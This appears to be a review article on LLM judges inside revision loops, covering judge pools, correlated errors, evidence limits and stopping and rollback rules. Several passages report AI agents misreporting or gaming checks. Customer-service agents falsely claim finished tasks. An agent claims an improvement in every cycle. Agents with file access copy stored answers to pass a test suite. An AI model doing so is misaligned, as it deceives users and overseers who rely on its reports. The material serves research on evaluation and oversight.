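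The researchers prove that ignoring dependence can cause errors that remain however many judges are added. In their example, the judges split fairly evenly on items of one type. On items of the other type, they nearly all vote the same way, usually correctly but sometimes wrongly. A rule that assumes independence treats a near-unanimous wrong vote as overwhelming evidence. If the rule instead accounts for the voting pattern, the near-unanimity identifies the item's type, whichever way the judges voted.

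They also tested the method on existing datasets with six judges. The table shows the share of items each rule labelled correctly.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same W for both labels | Ising model, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

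These gains don't contradict Kohli's negative result, because the two methods Kohli names, accuracy weighting and the Dawid–Skene model, both assume independence. Fitting the Ising models required no correct labels, but the experiments used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. In a loop, the fitted values might also become inaccurate when the writer changes. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not use their rules to decide which drafts to revise, so the effect on repairs and damage is unknown.

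### What averaging two raters improves

Ren and Ahn (2026) reported in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* how much a second rater improved the scoring of a business-analysis agent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately answered yes-or-no checklist questions about 259 of the agent's answers, and fixed rules turned their responses into scores.

About 86% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers, and the other 14% from inconsistency between the raters. The share due to the answers, a measure of reliability called the intraclass correlation, was therefore 0.86 for one rater. Averaging two raters halves the inconsistent part, so reliability rises to

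0.86 / (0.86 + 0.07) = 0.92.

The calculation does not detect errors the two raters share. If both score well-formatted reports 0.1 points too high, their average is also 0.1 points too high, and the reliability figure treats the excess as a real difference between answers. Ren and Ahn found almost no systematic difference between the raters, but this means only that the two raters were about equally generous. Both are Claude models. The researchers acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness, and they plan to compare the scores with human labels.

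The study also describes a fault that a second rater wouldn't fix. To save money, the system at first showed evaluators only the beginning and end of long answers, about 6% of a typical long report. About 90% of reports passed a check for internal contradictions when judged on these extracts. When the evaluator read 20 reports in full, only one passed. Two raters reading the same extracts could agree perfectly and still miss the contradictions.

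### Pools inside running loops

Most of the evidence above comes from offline tests, in which judges label a fixed set of items without any revision. No published experiment appears to have compared a single judge with a pool in an otherwise identical revision loop and reported the trigger rate, repairs, regressions and cost together. A few running systems provide part of that information.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a pool of judges. It describes a loop in which Nemotron models write, check and refine mathematical proofs. The loop scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two versions of the model, called RL and SFT, made up the pool, and each judged a proof eight times. The loop accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable.

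The team later compared this rule with others on 300 proofs from a run on 30 practice problems. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 labeled the proofs. GA is a third version of the model.

| Judges | Favourable verdicts required | FA | FR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 32% | 23% | 0.46 |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12% | 64% | 0.23 |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 5% | 69% | 0.26 |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1% | 81% | 0.18 |
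| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25% | 31% | 0.44 |
| GA, RL and SFT | 24 of 24 | 1% | 83% | 0.16 |

The chosen pool has a lower J than any of its members and rejects four out of five correct proofs. It suits this loop because a false rejection does little harm, while a false acceptance ends the search. A rejected proof usually stays among the candidates for refinement, and the system can still submit it if nothing passes. In a loop that overwrites each rejected draft, the same pool could discard most correct proofs.

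Pairing RL with SFT helped because the two judges made different mistakes. Used by itself, SFT accepted eight incorrect proofs, and RL rejected six of them. GA rejected only two, although it would have rejected five or six if its errors had been independent of SFT's. One badly flawed proof received full marks in all 24 verdicts, so no voting rule could have rejected it.

The full system scored 188 of 210 points on the practice problems, compared with 162 to 180 for loops in which a single version did everything. This difference can't be attributed to the judge pool, because the full system also used several versions to write proofs and the runs did not use equal computing power. The labels are also uncertain because they came from other language models. As *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* points out, errors these graders share with the loop's judges would look like improvement.

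A strict pool can also break for technical reasons. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, ran a loop on an open problem about error-correcting codes and required approval from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve attempts reached the judges and none passed. In ten cases, Claude's reply was unreadable or its connection failed, and the system recorded a rejection. Those ten attempts could not have passed however good the proof was, but the logs looked like ordinary unanimous rejections.

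The pool was still useful because it blocked three claimed solutions that Gemini approved and GPT rejected. A loop with Gemini as its only judge would have announced a solution three times. No expert checked those three proofs. Xu and colleagues also point out that a majority vote would have blocked them, so these cases support using more than one judge but not requiring unanimity.

When any judge can veto a draft, larger pools reject more drafts because of technical failures. If each judge fails to return a readable verdict 5% of the time and the system counts failures as rejections, these failures alone will cause the system to reject 14% of drafts with three judges and 51% with 14. *AgentDecept* avoids the problem by retrying failed requests and recording any that still fail as judge errors.

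Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a similar rule with five calls to one model, OpenAI's o3, instead of five different judges. Their loop rewrote competition problems and accepted a version only after two unanimous rounds in a row. It sent 64 of 1,051 first versions (6.1%) to repair, and all 64 eventually passed.

The researchers calculate that a flawed problem had less than one chance in ten billion of passing. This assumes that each call misses a flaw 4% of the time and that the ten errors needed are independent. If the calls always made the same mistakes, the chance would be about 4%. The assumed miss rate is also doubtful, because it comes from checking 25 rejected versions, one of which had been rejected wrongly. That check measures false alarms, but the calculation depends on how often the calls miss flaws.

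*EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts results from clinical trial reports, shows how an additional veto can do harm. A verifier read the cited pages and formed its own answer, and the system dropped any value that the verifier did not reproduce. Of the dropped values, 53% were correct. The verifier's objections corrected 0.26% of all table cells and made 0.34% wrong. When the system instead passed the objections to another agent as information, they corrected 0.38% and again made 0.34% wrong.

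### Cost and the number of judges

A pool multiplies the number of judge calls, and a strict rule also increases the number of revisions. In the example with 297 drafts, one judge checks every draft, starts 39 revisions and checks each result, which takes 336 calls. Three judges, when a single veto is enough to start a revision, make about 1,160 calls and start 90 revisions. With R at 50% and D at 25%, the three judges yield about three more correct answers than the one judge.

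Consulting the judges in sequence avoids some of these calls without changing any verdict. If a single veto is enough to reject a draft, judging can stop at the first rejection, which reduces the calls on first drafts from 891 to about 780. A majority vote needs the third judge only when the first two disagree, which reduces the calls to about 650. However, stopping at the first rejection leaves the reviser with only one judge's complaints.

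Using cheaper judges can offset the cost of the extra calls. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a varied jury of smaller models outperformed a single frontier judge for as little as one-seventh of the cost. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), a jury of four small models helped choose which agent's plan to follow. Replacing the jury with any one of its members lowered success on search tasks from 67.3% to between 65.0% and 66.4%, and raised the price from $0.21 to between $0.25 and $0.32 per million tokens. The jury saved money by choosing agents better, and this benefit may not carry over to a loop that only accepts or rejects drafts.

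The benefit of adding judges usually fades quickly. In Kohli's test, the first five supplied 90% of the nine judges' effective votes. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), models look for faulty steps in mathematical solutions and then deliberate. For three of its four panels, three jurors came within 1.3 points of the largest jury. Its jury of frontier models did as well with two members as with five, because GPT-5.4 in effect decided the verdict. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that results on two tasks were best with five to eight judges and slightly worse with more.

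Another way to reduce computation is to keep a single evaluator inside the loop and use the pool only on drafts that pass. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which creates training tasks for agents that operate computers, has one model review each task for up to five rounds. A varied group of critics then votes on the tasks that model accepted, so the pool runs once per accepted task instead of once per round. A pool used this way filters out bad tasks but does not repair them, unless the system sends the rejected ones back for revision.

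## Tests, tools and better evidence for the judge

Adding judges does not help when all of them lack the same fact. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not estimate the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it rejected the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

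A judge can also give a wrong verdict when it has all the evidence it needs. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that reviewed a code library in which catch-all blocks silently discarded every error. The judge's review praised the blocks as defensive programming and gave the library four out of five. A stronger model or more training might correct that mistake, but neither would give a judge the contents of three passages it had not seen.

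### Drafts that look the same to the judge

Suppose a customer-service agent handles 200 refund requests and issues the refund in 100 of them. It ends 90 of the successful cases and 70 of the failed ones with the message "Your refund has been processed". It ends the other 40 cases with a vaguer message. A judge that sees only the final message has to treat the 160 identical messages alike. Its best rule is to accept them and reject the vaguer ones, which gives an FA of 70%, an FR of 10% and a J of 0.2.

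In general, if e stands for everything the judge might see, then for any judge

J ≤ ½ Σ |P(e | correct) − P(e | wrong)|,

where the sum runs over all possible values of e. In the example, the limit is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|), or 0.2. If correct and wrong drafts produce the same evidence equally often, the limit is 0 and the judge can only guess. A clearer prompt, a larger model or a vote among judges with the same evidence cannot raise the limit. Information theory has a related result, the data-processing inequality, by which no processing of a signal can add information about its source.

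The limit also means that FA and FR add up to at least 80% in the example. The judge can catch more failed refunds only by rejecting more successful ones. If it could look up each refund in the database, both rates could fall to zero.

A stronger model knows more, so it can judge some claims without being shown evidence. For example, a judge that knows Australia's capital can reject "The capital of Australia is Sydney" without a source, because the claim is wrong in every conversation. But "Your refund has been processed" is true for some customers and false for others, and a judge can't tell which from general knowledge. Background knowledge therefore helps a judge get closer to the limit set by the evidence it is shown, but does not raise that limit.

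The evidence so far fits this argument. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested three judges that differed in price but checked claims about equally badly without the source document. In another test, the same judges looked for errors that people had marked in answers based on retrieved passages. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. The best judge without the passages scored 0.217, while the worst judge with them scored 0.336. The researchers caution that three similar scores show a plateau but do not rule out a more knowledgeable model doing better.

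Checking the same text more closely did not help either. When the researchers added a detector for contradictions within each answer, the share of marked errors found fell from 65% to 30%. Most of these answers were internally consistent but contradicted their sources.

As in the video-repair loop, the relevance of the judge's evidence mattered more than the amount. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source. It also made slightly more false complaints, 3.7 per error-free answer instead of 3.4. When it was given a source from a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source.

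### Judges that overlook the evidence they have

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs where customer-service agents claimed to have completed a task but the database showed they had not. Five judges, with five different prompts, read transcripts of these runs and of successful ones. Their area under the ROC curve for telling the two apart never exceeded 0.65, even when they also received the full task specification. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

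The transcripts therefore contained a usable signal that the judges missed. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of success, whatever the outcome. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the classifier was trained on labelled runs and the judges were not. Advani also identified the false claims partly by the wording of the agent's last message, which could make them easier for a word-based classifier to find. But the rest of the transcript also contained the signal. In a separate test, a classifier that read only the last message scored 0.934, and one that read everything else scored 0.924.

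Advani reports an even lower score for judges, 0.54, on a second benchmark, but this is weak evidence that they judge poorly. Every run in that test had failed, and the two groups of runs differed only in whether the agent admitted it. A perfect judge of task completion would have rejected them all and scored about 0.5.

### A strict judge against the measured outcome

To find out which problem a judge has, a tester can keep the same judge and change whether the evidence of success is visible. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* did this with an agent that edited a sign-up website, including its landing page, sign-up steps and marketing copy. A program simulated visitors, whose chance of signing up depended on page size, the number of steps, text length and whether there was a clear call to action. Neither the agent nor the judge could see this program.

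In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, which went live if accepted and was undone before the next cycle if rejected. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to accept a change, testing each in three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them.

The strict judge was a stronger model than the agent. It received the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt required evidence, made rejection the default and included a warning that decorative additions could slow the page and reduce sign-ups. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

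| Basis for accepting a change | Harmful or useless changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Average sign-ups at the peak | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| Strict judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

The site started at 33 sign-ups, so all three methods improved it. The agent made large gains early, then proposed plausible additions that reduced sign-ups, and the first two methods accepted some of these. The method that used measured sign-ups has no errors in the table by definition, because it accepted a change exactly when the simulated number rose.

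The strict judge's FA was 40% and its FR 37.5%, which gives a J of about 0.23. These rates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 17% to 69% for FA and 14% to 69% for FR. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would separate good changes from bad at least this well about a third of the time. Each cycle also built on the one before it, so the 18 verdicts are not fully independent.

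The judge's reasons were plausible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the banner seemed to make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could calculate the size of the page but could not determine how strongly page size affected these visitors.

In a control task, success meant meeting five listed requirements, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. The same judge made no errors on this task, but relying on the agent's own report still led to accepting every change. This suggests that missing information caused the judge's errors on the first task. It isn't conclusive, because checking a list is also easier than predicting how visitors will behave.

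The size of the gap also depends on the simulator's design, which penalized many additions that designers usually recommend. The researchers respond that most ideas experts found plausible also failed to help in published experiments on real websites. Their measure is also open to question. The judge rejected removing a verification step because that would bring in unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted the removal as a gain of seven, but a business might well agree with the judge.

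When the researchers told the agent only whether each change had passed, the site still ended at 110 sign-ups on average, compared with 113 when the agent also saw the measured numbers. Most of the benefit apparently came from correct verdicts, and little from the extra detail.

Real outcomes are harder to use because they arrive late and vary by chance. Suppose a change raises the share of visitors who sign up from 3.0% to 3.3%. A test needs about 53,000 visitors for each version of the page to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would need three and a half months to decide on one revision. A loop that has to decide within minutes needs a measure it can check immediately, and that measure may predict the real outcome poorly.

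### Checking the result instead of the report

A judge can often collect missing evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reviews judges that re-read files, query databases, run code or look up sources before they decide. These checks can reveal system state that the agent's log does not record and supply outside facts that the judge lacks. The survey reports uneven gains on benchmarks of people's preferences between responses, but these benchmarks are a limited test of such judges because there may be little to look up.

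The gains are clearer where the task changes something a program can inspect. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging 120 runs by agents that operate desktop software. A program that read the application's exact state matched people's verdicts on 113 runs, while a language-model judge that searched the agent's record for evidence matched them on 95. Some errors are hard to see in a screenshot but obvious in the file, such as when an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

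Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured how much this kind of observation adds to a complete loop. The system, a business analyst sold by the company Leni, edits spreadsheets in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook with software that can write formulas but not calculate them, so the model does not see the resulting values.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, opens the saved file and recalculates every formula.
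3. Separate code reads the new values back from the file.
4. A small model trained for this job compares the values with the task.
5. If the small model reports a discrepancy, Opus attempts a fix and the check runs again, for at most two rounds.

The loop ran on 397 of 400 benchmark tasks. Of the first results, 357 were right and 40 were wrong. The checker caught eight of the wrong ones and raised no false alarms, so FA was 80% and FR was 0%. Opus repaired six of the eight, which brought the loop to 91.4%. The ceiling for these tasks was 91.9%.

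Across all 400 tasks, the loop raised accuracy from 89.75% to 91.25%, or 1.5 percentage points. The full system scored 11 points higher than Opus alone did on a public leaderboard, so most of that gain came from prompts and the surrounding software.

A judge that sees the actual result can still miss most errors. Recalculation shows what a formula produces, but a model still has to decide whether that is what the user wanted. Dastidar has not yet classified the 32 missed errors, so it is unclear how many came from this decision. Catching all 32 would add 24 correct answers at the same repair rate, while repairing every error already caught would add only two.

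When Opus did the comparison itself, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. Dastidar attributes the difference to the checker's independence from the model that wrote the workbook. But the small model had also received special training, and the experiment didn't include an independent model without it. Each result also came from a single run, so the four-task difference could be chance. Dastidar is Leni's chief executive, and nobody outside the company has replicated the results.

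### Fixed checks that outrank the judge

When a fixed check and a judge disagree, the loop needs a rule for which one to follow. Wahi's system improves the written instructions of AI agents that review contracts and other documents. One model proposes an edit and another, called the Teacher, judges it. Before the Teacher sees the edit, a program limits its size, searches it for commands to read files or run software, and confirms that the required output format is intact. The system rejects an edit that fails any of these checks, even if the Teacher would have approved it. If the edit passes the checks and the Teacher approves it, the system applies it, reruns the test cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

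An edit is thus rejected if it fails any fixed check. An edit that passes them all may still be unacceptable, because the checks cover only a few known faults. Jin and Chen instead let passing tests overturn a code reviewer's rejection, which is safe only if the tests cover nearly everything the task requires.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the edit passed the fixed checks and the Teacher approved it, but the pass rate then fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher could read the edit but not see its effects, which appeared only when the system ran the tests. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so some of the smaller drops may have been chance.

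Fixed checks can also raise false alarms. The model that wrote the edits was allowed to add up to three examples at a time, but the program rejected any edit with more than one. According to Wahi, this mismatch caused two of the 13 rejections.

Other failures got past the automated checks or came from the tests themselves:

- In an early prototype, an edit replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, so the program filled in a 3 out of 5 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the broken prompt. The log counts this among the 13 interventions, although by Wahi's account only a human audit caught it.
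- A fault in importing data marked some contract clauses as compliant when human reviewers had called them violations. The loop then deleted correct rules about tax clauses to match the labels. Rerunning the tests could not reveal the mistake, because the tests contained it.
- Agents with access to files found stored answers and passed all 47 cases in one suite. Without that access, the same instructions passed 68.1%.

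Wahi discovered the copied answers because the expected verdict in one faulty case was that a full stop in a standard preamble was a fatal violation. No honest agent would give that answer. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Some judgments have no fixed check. One agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed it for overlooking a stray semicolon. Wahi lists ranking violations by seriousness as an open problem, along with deciding whether two differently worded explanations make the same point. Mechanical substitutes can be too crude. One program required at least 50% word overlap with a reference passage, so it rejected correct quotations that left out standard introductory wording.

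### Repairing a faulty check

When success is visible in files or databases, a model can write the check and improve it as gaps are found. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had Claude write checking programs for 30 tasks that involve organizing or editing files. For each task, Claude also described several correct and incorrect results to test the program on. The programs' verdicts matched those of the benchmark's hand-written checks on all 141 results.

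This perfect score is weak evidence because Claude wrote both the programs and the test cases. A harder test used 122 different results that agents later produced. The programs accepted three of the 75 wrong results and rejected six of the 47 correct ones, for an FA of 4% and an FR of 13%. But this sample was selective, because the system had kept only the result each program ranked highest in a round.

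One of the three false accepts came from a task to copy a folder structure without its files and put a placeholder in each empty folder. The checking program looked for placeholders in only five of the eight folders that needed them. GLM-5.2, the weaker of two agents, left the placeholders out of the other three folders and still passed.

To repair the program, the system compared this result with a correct one from a stronger agent. It turned the differences into pairs of test cases, one with the fault and one without. A revised program had to classify the new cases correctly, accept the stronger agent's result, reject the faulty one and leave all earlier verdicts unchanged. The revision added three lines to the program. GLM-5.2 then tried again and produced a correct result.

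The same method repaired the other two programs, but GLM-5.2 still could not complete those tasks because it could not fix the errors that the better checks exposed.

The method also can't check what a program can't observe. For three of 21 database tasks, the available view of the database did not show enough to determine success. Hand-written checks also don't always cover the whole task. On one web task, the benchmark's check mainly tested a table's format and number of rows, so a table with wrong values could pass.

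The repairs also depended on the benchmark's hand-written checks to identify the three false accepts and confirm that the stronger agent's results were correct. Many real loops have no such checks. Li and colleagues considered flagging any accepted result that differed from the stronger agent's. In their data, this would have caught all three false accepts, but it would also have flagged 10 of 18 correct results.

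## Stopping rules and keeping the earlier draft

A designer can limit the damage from a poor judge and a careless reviser by ending the loop sooner or by returning an earlier draft instead of the latest one. Wu and colleagues tested both approaches. Their stopping rule uses eight verdicts on each draft to update b, the estimated probability that the draft is correct. The loop revises only while b is below R/(R + D), the break-even point for rejected drafts.

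### From eight verdicts to one decision

Before any verdict, b equals the share of first drafts that are correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the draft is correct by (1 − FR)/FA, and each rejection multiplies them by FR/(1 − FA).

In the stress setting, where the researchers had altered the reviser's copy of each problem, 70% of first drafts were correct, so the odds start at 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With the measured rates (FA 36.4%, FR 17.7%), an acceptance multiplies the odds by 2.26 and a rejection by 0.278. If four of the eight verdicts are acceptances, the odds become

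2.33 × 2.26⁴ × 0.278⁴ ≈ 0.37,

so b is 0.37/1.37, or 0.27. The reviser's rates (R 32.0%, D 78.6%) put the threshold at 0.29, so the loop revises, although the expected gain is only about two percentage points. With five acceptances, b would be 0.75 and the loop would keep the draft.

After a revision, b becomes (1 − D)b + R(1 − b), here 0.29, and eight new verdicts update it again. If six of them are acceptances, b rises to 0.81 and the loop returns the revised draft. These are the votes from the earlier example, in which a revision made a correct arithmetic answer wrong. With the true rates, the rule would have returned the wrong answer, and its estimated chance of being right would have been 81%.

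The same votes can lead to different decisions with different revisers. In the favourable setting, where the reviser breaks only 2% of correct drafts, the threshold is 0.95. If a first draft gets six acceptances, b is 0.92 and the loop revises it. In the stress setting, b is 0.96 for the same six acceptances and the loop stops.

A real loop has to estimate the rates. Wu and colleagues estimated R and D from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after a revision. They estimated FA and FR without labels, using a statistical procedure that sorted drafts into two groups by how many acceptances each had received and treated the group with more acceptances as the correct one.

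### Results with a sabotaged reviser

The main experiment ran Qwen2.5-3B on 500 arithmetic problems in the stress setting.

| Procedure | Final answers correct | Average number of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 70.0% | 0 |
| One forced revision | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five forced revisions | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop when at least five of eight verdicts accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least seven of eight accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
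| Stopping rule, estimated rates | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Stopping rule, true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

The stopping rule scored 60.6 points higher than five forced revisions, but leaving every draft unrevised would have achieved nearly all of that gain. Its lead over no revision was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so the experiment does not establish that the loop helped.

Forced revision ignores the verdicts, so its accuracy collapses because the reviser damages correct drafts, not because of false alarms. Accuracy after one forced round follows from R and D alone: 0.7 × (1 − 0.786) + 0.3 × 0.320 = 0.246. False alarms matter in the rows where verdicts control the loop. Requiring seven acceptances instead of five sends back more correct drafts, and accuracy falls by almost 13 points.

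Oddly, the rule did better with estimated rates than with true ones, probably because an estimation error made it more cautious, which helps when the reviser breaks nearly four in five correct drafts. The estimation procedure put FA at 17% instead of 36%, which makes each acceptance look like stronger evidence. A four-to-four split then gives a b of about 0.7, and the loop keeps the draft.

### Rates that change from round to round

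The rule uses the reviser's first-round rates throughout. If those rates stayed constant, repeated forced revision would move accuracy towards R/(R + D) from any starting point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives an equivalent result, which in the notation used here is

accuracy after t rounds = L + (1 − R − D)ᵗ × (q − L), where L = R/(R + D).

In the stress setting, this predicts about 29% from the second round on. The measured figure after three rounds was 12.2%, so later revisions must have repaired fewer wrong drafts or broken more correct ones than the first revision did.

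In the favourable setting, Wu and colleagues measured a fall in the repair rate from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first. If D is still 2% by then, the break-even point has dropped from 0.95 to about 0.62, and a rule that keeps the 0.95 threshold will revise drafts that should be left alone.

A more extreme test started with drafts cut off at 256 tokens. Two forced rounds of revision completed many of them and raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. The researchers then began altering the reviser's copy of the problem, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth round. With the stopping rule, final accuracy was 69.3%, or 72.0% when the rule used the true rates. The rule considers only one round ahead and could not detect that the reviser had changed.

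### Why the rule failed with an uninformative judge

Llama-3-8B accepted 39% of correct drafts and 36% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.03. It broke 94% of the correct drafts it revised and repaired only 5% of the wrong ones. Accuracy was 80.3% on first drafts, and the stopping rule reduced it to 22.3%.

The cause was estimating the judge's errors without labels. When correct and wrong drafts receive almost the same number of acceptances, the votes do not form two distinct groups. The procedure estimated FR at 27% with 120 drafts and 7.7% with 300, while the true value was 60.9%, so more data made the estimate worse.

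A correct draft typically received about three acceptances out of eight. With the true rates, such a vote is almost no evidence either way, and b stays at about 0.80, far above the threshold of 0.05. With FR at 7.7%, five rejections look like overwhelming evidence of an error, and b falls to about 0.002. The loop then sends a probably correct draft to a reviser that will almost certainly break it. Wu and colleagues write that underestimating FR inflated b, but under their own formula it lowers b whenever rejections are common.

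A large estimation error is not always harmful. For Mistral-7B, the estimate of FA was 66 points too low, yet the rule's result was within 0.4 points of its result with the true rates. This reviser repaired so little that the threshold was 0.015, and few drafts fell below it with either the estimated or the true rates. For Llama, too, the labelled pairs alone showed that revision was almost always harmful, so a designer could have turned revision off without estimating the judge's rates.

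### Keeping the draft unless the new one clearly wins

For such judges, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that does not estimate any rates. The loop keeps the first draft as the current best and replaces it only if a later draft receives at least five more acceptances out of eight than the current best. It then returns the best draft instead of the latest one.

| Setting | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Keep-best rule |
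|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stress | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, stress | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500 | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Single tool calls (BFCL) | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

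With Llama, the keep-best rule restored accuracy to 79.3%, one point below the accuracy without revision. Dropping the five-vote margin and returning the draft with the most acceptances would have lowered accuracy by 45 points, because the highest count among six drafts is mostly luck when the judge is uninformative. If the verdicts are independent, a wrong draft has only about a 0.6% chance per round of beating a correct one by five votes.

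The margin also blocks good revisions. A draft with four or more acceptances can never be replaced, because a revision would need at least nine, more than any draft can receive. In the favourable setting, about half of the wrong first drafts would be locked in this way if verdicts were independent. The keep-best rule reached 81.0% in that setting, compared with 87.5% for five forced revisions, which was about half of the available gain.

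The simpler method did at least as well as the stopping rule in five of the seven settings, including the main experiment. But Wu and colleagues chose its margin of five after trying every value from zero to eight on the same saved runs, so some of the method's success may come from that choice. The method also needs many verdicts, 48 for a first draft and five revisions, because it does not end the loop. In five of the seven settings, no method beat keeping the first draft.

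### Rolling back after a fall in the score

*ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a rollback rule with the opposite default. Its system for editing slide presentations normally returns the latest version, and goes back to an earlier one only if the judge's score has fallen. The judge, GPT-5.5, compares the edited slides with the originals and scores from 0 to 5 how well the edit follows the user's instruction. The loop stops at a score of 4 or after three versions.

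Thirty-five of the 53 tasks passed the first check. The other 18 were revised, and the score rose in 13, stayed the same in two and fell in three, by at most one point each. Rollback undid all three falls and raised the average score from 4.45 to 4.49.

That is partly true by construction, because the same judge produced the scores that triggered the rollback and measured the regressions. If the judge wrongly marks down a good revision, rollback discards it and the measured average still rises. Jang and colleagues had two outside models score the first and last versions of the 18 revised tasks. Those scores showed average gains of 0.61 and 0.56 points, compared with 0.94 from GPT-5.5, and two and three regressions. However, the paper gives no outside scores for the versions that rollback selected. Average visual quality, which GPT-5.5 scored separately and which did not affect the rollback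 decision, rose from 4.02 to 4.06.

The better default depends on the reviser. In *ACE*, improvements outnumbered regressions by 13 to 3, so it makes sense to keep the new version by default. In the stress setting, most revisions of correct drafts made them incorrect, so the default should be to keep the earlier draft.

A system can also learn when to go back to an earlier answer. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) trained a small controller that chooses after each round whether to return the latest draft, return a rollback answer or revise again. It estimates each option's chance of success and subtracts a penalty for computation, so the expected gain from another revision has to exceed the penalty.

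On reasoning problems with reference answers, 60.3% of first drafts were correct. Revising for a fixed number of rounds, chosen on separate data, raised accuracy to 68.1%, while the controller reached 68.4% with 16% less computation. A simple rollback heuristic reached 66.8%. Removing the controller's rollback option lowered its utility, which combines accuracy and computation, by about one point. The saving in computation is better established than any gain in accuracy. The controller must be trained on complete runs of the loop with known answers, and retrained whenever the model, judge or prompt changes.

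### Starting a revision on uncertainty

The rules so far determine when to stop revising and what to return, but a loop can also change what starts a revision. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026), the judge can mark each requirement "unknown" as well as "satisfied" or "violated". An approval that cites no valid evidence counts as unknown.

Their system first writes several candidates and picks the best. It starts a repair if every candidate scores below 0.5, or if at least three judgments on essential requirements are mostly unknown. So a candidate with a good score can still go to repair if the judge could not confirm enough about it. The system repairs the winner and the runner-up, and also writes one solution with a new approach. The original winner stays in the final selection, so a bad repair does not automatically replace it.

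On 117 of 1,055 LiveCodeBench programming problems, all five of Gemma 4 31B's initial candidates were wrong. Choosing among those candidates could not have solved any of the 117, but the repair system solved 18. For Qwen3-32B, all five were wrong on 215 problems, and the repair system solved seven. Overall, the repair system solved 14 more problems with Gemma and ten more with Qwen than a method that only ranks the original candidates.

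Keeping the original winner did not prevent every loss. In one case, all five of Qwen's original programs were correct and the system still returned a wrong one. Across two models and eight benchmarks, the system beat the ranking method in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. Because the ranking method also scores candidates differently, and Tomihari and Ichikawa did not test the trigger for unknowns separately, it is unclear how many of the repairs depended on that trigger.

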